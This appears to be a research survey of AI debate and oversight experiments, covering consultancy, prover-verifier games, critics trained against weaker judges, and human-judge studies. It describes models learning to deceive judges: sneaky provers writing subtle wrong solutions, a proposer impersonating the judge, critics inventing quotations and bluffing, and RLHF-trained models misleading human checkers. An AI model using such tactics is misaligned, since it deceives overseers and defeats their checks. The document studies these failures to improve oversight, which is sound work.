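| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% | No |
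| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% | No |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with a chance to reply | 77% | Yes |

Seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between single consultancy and debate come from letting the judge consider a case for each answer. The debaters' replies seem to have added little, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, which had no replies. This fits poorly with the original theory of debate, which depends on debaters refuting each other.

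Training against an opponent still mattered. With only one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and the judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training. The judge was more accurate with every version of the debater from halfway through training onward than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant.

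The speeches suggest why. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the imitation-only version. The consultant seems to have quoted less as training went on, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. An untrained GPT-4o, used as a second judge, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge did, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultants was only 0.51, so they had probably learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against.

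### Consultants and a trusting judge

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but the NYU researchers found no such decline. Much of the difference probably comes from how willing each judge was to believe a consultant. An untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the NYU consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant had any training in persuasion. The judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment sided with the strongest consultants 80–92% of the time, according to samarnesen. The tuned NYU judge no longer favoured the consultant.

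As described earlier, Khan and colleagues' judge sided with consultants so often that each gain in their persuasiveness lowered the maximum accuracy it could reach. When a judge sides with consultants less than half the time, greater persuasiveness raises that maximum, because the judge must be rejecting some right answers. If such a judge sides with them in a fraction *a* of cases, its accuracy can be at most 0.5 + *a*. The NYU judge sided with the imitation-only consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about 50% of the time, so its maximum accuracy rose from 86% to about 100%.

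The NYU experiment stopped at about the point where extra persuasiveness would begin to lower the upper limit on the judge's accuracy. If the researchers had kept training the consultant against the same fixed judge, accuracy might have fallen.

The steady accuracy also hides a more successful liar. Suppose the judge was 68% accurate with both the imitation-only and the fully trained consultant, which fits the reported lack of a trend. The judge must then have believed the consultant this often:

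| Consultant | When defending the right answer | When defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54% | 18% |
| Fully trained | 68% | 32% |

Training would have made both true and false arguments 14 points more convincing. Accuracy would not change, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would miss that false arguments succeeded almost twice as often.

### A prover rewarded for convincing errors

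The Anthropic and NYU debaters earned the same reward for winning with a true answer as with a false one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model specifically for convincing a judge that a wrong solution was right. In their experiment at OpenAI, a *prover* writes a solution to a grade-school maths problem, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores it. A prompt tells the prover to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover should write convincing wrong ones. Both roles use the same model weights.

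The researchers wanted solutions that people can check. A prover trained only to get the right answer became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. The researchers hoped that a prover that had to convince a small verifier would write more clearly, and that the sneaky prover would keep the verifier from being convinced too easily.

Each round of training had two stages:

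1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning.

Both models started each round from their original weights. Only the verifier's training examples changed from one round to the next.

The prover's reward depended on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

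| | Correctness fits the role | Correctness does not fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| *V*′ above zero | *V*′ | −*V*′ |
| *V*′ zero or below | −1 | −1 |

Under this rule, an unconvincing solution always scores badly, even when it is correct or incorrect as the prover was instructed to make it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could probably recognise a sneaky solution without checking the maths, which would make those solutions poor training material for it.

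#### How hard the verifier was to fool

With the better reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in each new round to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated as highly as correct ones. Sharing weights with the helpful prover might have slowed it down, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers. They rewarded two of them only for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, and a third for any solution that did.

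These attackers also needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attacker kept succeeding until the last of the five rounds.

The verifier's size relative to the prover also affected training. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers had not fully tuned either setup, so these failures may have other causes.

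Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks far from complete, and the step counts apply only to the attackers they trained. The results show that retraining the verifier made lying harder, but not that it made lying impossible.

#### What people could check

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the last round, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original prover, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness.

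Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that lies developed to fool a small model can also fool people. This evidence comes from a pilot study with ten contractors that the researchers themselves consider flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so their judgment may have worsened because they grew tired.

The later lies look subtler. In one from the initial round, the prover multiplies 3 by 60 and gets 150, then subtracts 110 from 150 and gets 33. In one from round three, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gives each flatmate's share as $100 instead of $75. Every step after the division follows correctly,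 and a reader with 45 seconds could easily miss the error.

### What the experiments show about a trained liar

In self-play, the honest debater improves along with the liar because they are the same model. This setup suits a developer who plans to train debaters by self-play, but it doesn't show what would happen if the liar improved more than its opponent. Radhakrishnan came closest to testing this by pairing debaters of different strengths. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater. The trained judge was less affected than the original one, but still strongly affected.

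Sharing weights does not prevent a model from learning tactics that serve only the false side. Anthropic's debater learned its "at first glance" opening specifically for wrong answers. But debaters defending wrong answers were not always lying. The NYU prompts told the model which answer to defend, but not whether it was true. When the researchers let the imitation-only model choose a side, it picked the right answer only 66% of the time. On many of the remaining questions, it may have believed the wrong answer, and so defended it sincerely and the right answer half-heartedly.

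The debaters also had little training. Anthropic's results cover 50 training steps. The NYU team trained its small model on about 15,000 pairs of speeches and adjusted only a small set of added weights, whereas Kenton and colleagues later updated all the weights of a much more capable model. Arnesen and colleagues expect that larger models and more computation could produce much more persuasive debaters, but accept that stronger models might learn to use *obfuscated arguments*, long and complicated chains of reasoning with an error that the honest side cannot point out concisely. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that models are still not very good at debating or judging, and that a competitive result would probably take as much investment as companies already put into training on human feedback.

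OpenAI's separate attackers are the best evidence here about a model dedicated to lying. They trained for thousands of steps, had far more computing power than the verifier, and shared no weights with an honest player. Their early successes show that training can produce convincing lies even when the judge has learned from labelled examples. But the verifier read each solution with nobody to point out the error, so the setup was closer to a consultancy than a debate. The results don't show whether an honest opponent would have exposed these attackers.

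Both OpenAI and Anthropic also used known answers to train their judges. A developer who needs oversight usually has no answer key, so the judge would have to apply what it learned on solved problems to unsolved ones. Neither team tested whether it could. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, then training a debater on a new task and checking whether the judge still reaches the right answers. Radhakrishnan also proposed testing debate under the assumption that the models are already scheming against their overseers.

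## Critics trained by reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

In 2026, two teams trained pairs of players in which one worked out its own answer and the other learned to attack it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had instead assigned answers to its debaters. Both 2026 teams measured whether the answers became more correct with training.

### The game and its baselines

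The basic game is the one Arcadia Alignment studied with best-of-N. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge with frozen weights decides whether the solution is correct. In longer versions the proposer replies, and the critic may then respond. The critic receives whatever reward the proposer loses.

The same model plays both roles with different prompts, and reinforcement learning updates it after each batch of debates. The rewards come only from the judge. The experimenters keep an answer key, but they use it only to measure the effects of training.

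The experiment compares debate with two simpler kinds of training. The one-player baseline has no critic and uses the judge's verdict on the solution as the reward. The other rewards a solution when its final answer matches the answer key. If the critic helps, debate's results should fall between those of the other two.

### Better answers and a worse judge

One small team ran the game on the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both roles, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Each training step covered 64 problems, with eight debates on each. The team estimated that a 100-step run cost about $250.

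The proposer became more accurate on problems held back from training. Its final accuracy was higher than the one-player baseline's but lower than that of a model trained on the answer key, whether the debate stopped after one critique or continued for two more turns. When Qwen was also the judge, the methods performed about the same, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

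Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts agreed with the answer key much less often after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

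A proposer can improve while its judge deteriorates because the learning algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose four attempts are correct and four are wrong, and the critic has pushed the judge to reject nearly everything, so the correct attempts get an average reward of 0.10 and the wrong ones 0.02. The overall average is 0.06, so the correct attempts still score above it and become more likely. The proposer would stop learning from the judge only if correct and wrong attempts received the same average reward.

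The team suggests that a developer who cares only about the proposer's answers might accept such a critic. That seems risky, because a run of about 100 steps doesn't show how long the ranking would last.

The plotted results come from a single random seed, though the team says its other runs were consistent with them. The team put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the one-player baseline, and it did not isolate the effect of a note in the debaters' prompts that encouraged them to seek the truth. It presents the results as "signs-of-life" and does not claim that one method is better than another.

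The team attributes the critic's behaviour to two features of the game. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, and it speaks last. A designer could penalize the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or have both players write their closing statements at the same time. The team doesn't know whether these changes would make the game robust or just lead to a series of subtler failures.

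### Measuring judge hacking in both directions

Kenton and colleagues trained a much more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

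They define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) during training. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, *FN* the correct ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *TN* the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The invented figures below show why it suits this game. Of 100 solutions, 70 are correct:

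| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Hacked by the critic | 10 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 39% | 0.16 |

Accuracy doesn't reflect much of the damage in the second row, because a judge that accepts nearly every solution is still right whenever the solution is correct. MCC falls steeply whichever player does the hacking.

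### Results at Google DeepMind

In the one-player baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily. When training included a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| One player, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
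| One player, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than about this two-point gain. Finding the peak requires an answer key, so a developer without one would not know when to stop training, and in the one-player game, training past the peak would make the model worse.

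The figures pool three baseline runs and four debate runs, but the answer-key condition had only one run. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

A more serious doubt is that slower training could delay hacking by itself. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A one-player baseline trained at the same pace would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

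Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the proposer hacked the judge faster. Splitting the solution into short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline.

#### What the players learned

As before, call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic who approved of her work. About 90% of her solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, the secretary always types the top one, and letter 8 is done by lunch. The solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 arrives right after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon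 or have been typed before lunch. After her answer, Alice added a series of remarks written as if Bob had found no flaws and the judge thought the logic was clean, and she ended one of them with "Easy win". The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted it.

Over the course of this training, the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob in the game, Alice stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob often conceded at first but rarely later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a number had to be real, but this seldom won him a majority of the votes.

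Some of Bob's criticism was excellent. Alice once tried to find the minimum of an expression by giving a variable the lowest value that her equations seemed to allow. Bob objected that the underlying cubic equation has only one real root at this value, when the problem needs three, and the judge agreed. In another debate, Bob accused Alice of contradicting herself in a correct solution to a logarithm problem. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against him.

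A true criticism can mislead the judge in this game, because the judge rules only on Alice's final answer. If she skips a step but gets the right answer, Bob gains by pointing out the gap. The judge then has to find the right answer independently, which is much harder than confirming that a step is missing. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

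#### Keeping the critic in check

All these results depend on a word limit, without which Bob would win almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a response went over, and training went similarly under each. At 150 words, Bob started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice stayed accurate.

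The 150-word limit doesn't make the test unfairly easy, because it is a rule of the protocol and a developer could impose it on any critic. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, so the limit weakens honest critics as well as dishonest ones.

In self-play, a steady win rate could mean that neither player is learning or that both are improving equally. To tell these apart, the researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which players forget how to expose lies. However, matches between neighbouring versions might miss a slow cycle.

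#### Why this judge held up

The critic gradually persuaded the judge in the Qwen experiment but mostly failed to at Google DeepMind. Speaking last can't fully explain this difference, because Bob, the critic in the main DeepMind game, also spoke last. The DeepMind judge was probably helped by Bob's word limit, by its own lengthy reasoning, and by a prompt warning that Bob had been told to find flaws.

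The difficulty of the problems may matter as much. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most of the MATH questions, and suspect that this is why the other team capped each of its outputs at 768 tokens. If 90% of solutions are correct, 90% of critiques attack a correct solution, so the critic mostly practises arguing for errors that don't exist. At about 70% accuracy, 30% of solutions contain a real error, so training gives the critic more incentive to learn to find them.

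### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. Alice alone hacked this judge quickly. Adding Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further. With her rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a single critique. The rebuttal had made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose performance was already stable.

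Against the weakened judge, Bob relied on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem, and he used capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. His valid points were nearly always about copying mistakes. Alice's rebuttals also used capitals and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides, perhaps because the two bluffs partly cancelled out.

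### Players told to mislead

In most experiments so far, researchers have created the adversary with either a prompt or a reward. Kenton and colleagues used both, telling the players to deceive and then training them on the usual rewards.

The deceptive Alice had to give a wrong final answer and hide the error that led to it. Her prompt advised her to first solve the problem correctly in her private reasoning, then plan a mistake and check that it changed the answer. The deceptive Bob had to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending Alice's solution when it was wrong and inventing a flaw when it was right.

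Both were clumsy at first. Alice drew conclusions that her working didn't support. On one problem she showed that every case she had tried was impossible, then answered 1024 anyway. She sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Bob was vague and pedantic, and he often overlooked obvious errors or conceded that bad mathematics was sound. His prompt told him to defend wrong solutions, so he may have been following instructions in some of these cases.

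#### What training overrode

With the deceptive prompt, Alice's accuracy started far below normal, but training raised it to about the same peak as without the prompt. By then, its solutions looked like those of an ordinary Alice. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

In the one-player game with the weakened judge, the Alice that was prompted to deceive took about 20% of the training steps to learn to disregard that instruction. Training on the reward then led it to deceive in a different way, by hacking the judge as the ordinary Alice had, though more slowly.

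The researchers tested the deceptive Bob only with the weakened judge and a deceptive Alice. Bob invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, training did not correct this, and the judge kept accepting its claims. The judge's verdicts were worse than in debates without deceptive prompts, although Alice reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

Bob's rewards suggest why he kept following only one of his two instructions. He lost reward when he defended a wrong solution, because this gave votes to Alice, and gained reward when he invented a flaw in a correct solution and the judge believed him. Training therefore discouraged the first behaviour and reinforced the second. The Bob trained with an ordinary prompt against the same weak judge also learned to bluff, so the prompt was at most part of the cause.

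The paper describes the experiment as showing that debate training overrides prompted misalignment. That holds when honesty earns more reward than deception. It usually does for Alice, because even a mediocre judge is more likely to accept a correct solution to a mathematics problem than a wrong one. On a question where a plausible falsehood wins as many votes as the truth, the same training would give a deceptive Alice no incentive to become honest.

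#### How hard a test it was

Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave models that have learned to misbehave for later work. Such models might resist correction in a way that prompted ones cannot reproduce, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that occurs, and they might rarely behave well. The prompted Alice was bad at following her instruction, and whenever she slipped and solved the problem, the reward could reinforce the slip. If a model with a learned habit of deception slipped once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts at a problem would include a correct one less than 1% of the time, so training would rarely have a correct attempt to reinforce.

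Recovered accuracy would also be ambiguous in such a model. The model might answer correctly because training had changed its aims, or because it had noticed that correct answers earn reward for now, and the accuracy curve would look the same either way. This ambiguity hardly arises with the prompted Alice, whose only known reason to deceive was a paragraph in its prompt.

A prompt is therefore a poor way to keep a model adversarial throughout a training experiment. It only sets the model's initial behavior, and training on the reward can remove that behavior within the first fifth of the run.

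### A prover that barely changed

Training can also fail to produce an adversary. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train *prover–estimator debate*, a protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim into simpler subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose probability it rates as least accurate and breaks it down further. When a subclaim is simple enough, a trusted *oracle* checks it. In theory, under certain conditions, a dishonest prover loses on average to a well-calibrated estimator.

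The experiments used claims about the QuALITY stories, with commercial language models as the oracle. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The estimator learned to reduce its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover earned reward for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct final answers.

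Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though it could read the story.

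Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents settle into degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator or stop conveying information. Their measurements don't support the claim about exploitation. The prover's KL divergence from its original version stayed almost flat, so it changed too little to have learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it received 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

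They blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, more than the experiment's scale. They may be right, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as limitations, and the experiment can't separate these causes. They also did not test obfuscated arguments.

The study provides little evidence about how the protocol would fare against a capable liar. It does show why experimenters should check that a "trained adversary" differs from the model they started with, for instance by measuring the KL divergence between the two or matching the adversary against its earlier self.

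### Does the critic need training?

Prompting a critic takes much less compute than training one, but Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary debates with frozen critics, called through an API, the proposer did no better than in the one-player baseline, or did worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. They report this result in part of one sentence and give no figures.

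Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite conclusion with best-of-N, finding that a prompted critic is enough on most questions.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the best-of-N experiment could not have detected small gains, and debate as a whole raised peak accuracy by only about two points at Google DeepMind. But an untrained critic reduced judge hacking in the best-of-N experiment and apparently did nothing useful at Google DeepMind, so the results still conflict on whether such a critic helps at all.

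#### How long the proposer optimises

A frozen critic and a frozen judge form a fixed scoring system. It is harder to fool than the judge alone, but its weaknesses don't change. A proposer that picks the best of 20 solutions has little chance of finding them, while one that trains for a whole run has thousands of attempts.

Best-of-N also treats every question separately. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems. Transfer to new problems fell sharply for mathematical skill, but less for the ability to win the judge's approval. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all problems, whereas a mathematical skill applies to only some of them. A frozen critic's blind spot would presumably be just as reusable, so a proposer in training could find it on one problem and exploit it on the rest.

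According to the write-up of the Qwen experiment, debates between untrained models also show only the direction in which training will first push them. Best-of-N sampling can imitate some later steps of training, as long as they don't depend on behaviour that was very rare at the start. A third approach without training lets models revise their strategy within the prompt after seeing feedback. When the researchers tried this, the debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge, but their behaviour seemed different from what reinforcement learning would find.

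The same team separates choices that set the starting point, such as prompts and initial weights, from those that steer training, such as the order of turns and the reward. It expects the starting point to matter less over a long training run. Alice's results in the misalignment experiment support this.

#### Different critics and judges

The prompts also differed, in that Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, while Bob's default prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Bob conceded often early in training. Among other things, training made him more persistent, as the other critic had been from the start. If the frozen critics at Google DeepMind used Bob's default prompt, they would have kept conceding throughout the run.

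Other differences make the conflict harder to explain. The best-of-N critic could not reason privately, so it lost credibility through false starts. This should have made a prompted critic look less useful, but the critic still helped.

A stronger judge could make a critic either more or less useful. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that debate improved on its baselines only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. A judge below that level can't use a good critique, but one that already solves most of the problems may not need it. The judge at Google DeepMind reasoned at length and solved two-thirds of the problems unaided, while the main judge in the best-of-N experiment answered in a single word. This difference probably isn't decisive, because the critic still helped when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason on the programming questions.

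The critic's ability may matter more. In the best-of-N experiment, the critic was the same model as the proposer and stronger than the judge. A frozen critic that starts out as capable as Alice falls behind as she improves, and may eventually have no more knowledge than the judge.

#### What training adds

Training the critic may not make it more truthful. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing Alice and training Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

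If training does not make Bob much better at conveying the truth, it may help mainly by keeping him changing, so that Alice can't settle on a trick that works. This is speculation, and the cross-play results are some evidence against it, because Bob seems to have stopped improving a quarter of the way through training, although he might have kept changing without getting stronger.

The Qwen team had not yet compared its trained critic with a frozen one. The team mentions forthcoming work in which a static critic may do better than a trained one, and says this would count against adversarial training, which is a large part of the case for debate. That work may be the best-of-N study, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

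The claim that a trained critic is essential rests on a single sentence of preliminary results, which is weak evidence. The finding that a prompted critic suffices is better documented, but only for a proposer that has optimised very lightly. I can only guess whether the critic needs training until someone compares no critic, a frozen critic and a trained critic, using the same model, prompts and judge, for long enough that the one-player baseline starts to decline. Freezing Bob a quarter of the way through while Alice continues training would also show whether the critic must keep learning or only needs some training.

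## Persuaders tested on human judges

Most of the trained debaters, provers and critics described so far had a language model as their judge, because reinforcement learning needs thousands of verdicts and people are slow and expensive. A trick that exploits one model's quirks may not work on a person. People have their own weaknesses, such as limited time and opinions they already hold.

Some experiments with people test whether a judge can find the correct answer to a question, so a liar succeeds when the judge gets it wrong. In others, participants rate their agreement with a political proposal before and after a conversation, and a persuader succeeds by changing the rating, whether or not the new opinion is better founded.

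### Student debaters and GPT-4

Experimenters can recruit people to play a capable liar instead of building one. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. They used hard questions from QuALITY, and only the debaters could read the story each question was about. Each debater defended an assigned answer in turns of up to 750 characters, which could include 250 characters of verified quotation.

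The judge could question the debaters, gave each answer a probability after every round, and decided when to stop. Participants competed on leaderboards. A judge who gave the correct answer probability *p* after choosing to continue *t* times scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who was 80% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scored −0.42, and one who was equally sure of the wrong answer scored −2.42. The small penalty for continuing kept judges from extending a debate so long that they saw most of the story. A debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for the answer that debater defended.

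Consultants had twice the space per turn. GPT-4 also played debater and consultant, guided only by a prompt. The judges were always people, and the table shows how often they were right:

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | Consultancies defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |

The last column explains much of the rest of the table. A human liar working alone fooled the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 lied (87%) than when it defended the right answer (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a botched lie exposes a dishonest consultant, while judges may never lose all their doubts about an honest one.

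With human experts as persuaders, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, where they hear only one expert (*p* = 0.04). A team that used only GPT-4 as the persuader would have concluded that judges gain nothing from hearing a second expert, because GPT-4 lied poorly and made consultancy look safer than it was.

GPT-4 was also worse at arguing for the truth, which probably explains why debate scored lower with GPT-4 than with people. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, months after the human debates began, and the participants changed over that time.

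Michael and colleagues expect the gap between debate and consultancy to widen as debaters and consultants become more skilled. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, and a better liar would hide it more often. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes.

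Tests with skilled human debaters give only an upper bound on a protocol's safety. Michael and colleagues accept that a strong dishonest strategy might exist that their debaters never found or gave up on too early. Those debaters were students with a few months of practice, who could not play the thousands of games that a model plays in training. Models may have been able to match the students through selection alone, since Khan and colleagues' best-of-16 debaters brought human judges to 88% accuracy on similar questions, though with different judges and rules.

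### Prompted debaters and people with prior beliefs

The QuALITY judges began with almost no opinion about the answer, but people who oversee AI will often have one, and it may be wrong. Carro and colleagues tested this situation in a 2026 experiment with ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about their topic.

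Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates in turns of up to 100 words. The debaters and the consultant each had to argue from an assigned general stance.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Accuracy in the consultancy group did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so debate produced a net gain of about 15 correct judgments. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. After reading, it was nine points ahead, a difference that could easily arise by chance with groups this small. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

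A larger experiment had similar results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Participants judged several claims each, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one debate.

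Model judges did not benefit as reliably. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but not the other commercial models when they had no assigned belief. One reason could be that most of these models were already right about 85% of the time or more before reading anything. Carro and colleagues therefore also prompted each model to hold a true or false general belief, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but accuracy barely changed for three other commercial models. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48% even without an assigned belief.

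High initial accuracy therefore doesn't explain all of the difference between people and models. However, a model told to hold a false belief may resist correction because, unlike a mistaken person, it is following instructions. In either case, a debater's success against a model judge is a poor predictor of its success against people.

The debaters in both experiments were prompted, so neither result shows how people would fare against a debater trained on their verdicts.

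### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

An older experiment shows what such training might do, although nobody told the model to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual way of making chat models helpful. People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the original model is trained to score well with the reward model.

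The experiment used two trained models with seven billion parameters each. One answered QuALITY questions and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The first model's rewards came from either a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments or one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. The second was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, which imitated the simple tests that people wrote when checking code.

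The researchers then hired 35 people to check answers and 10 computing students to check programs. The first group had three minutes and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often they accepted an incorrect output, and how often they were wrong overall:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
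|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The first model learned to support wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The second learned to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. On one problem, its program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58%. But the checker's own tests showed only the untrained model's program to be wrong.

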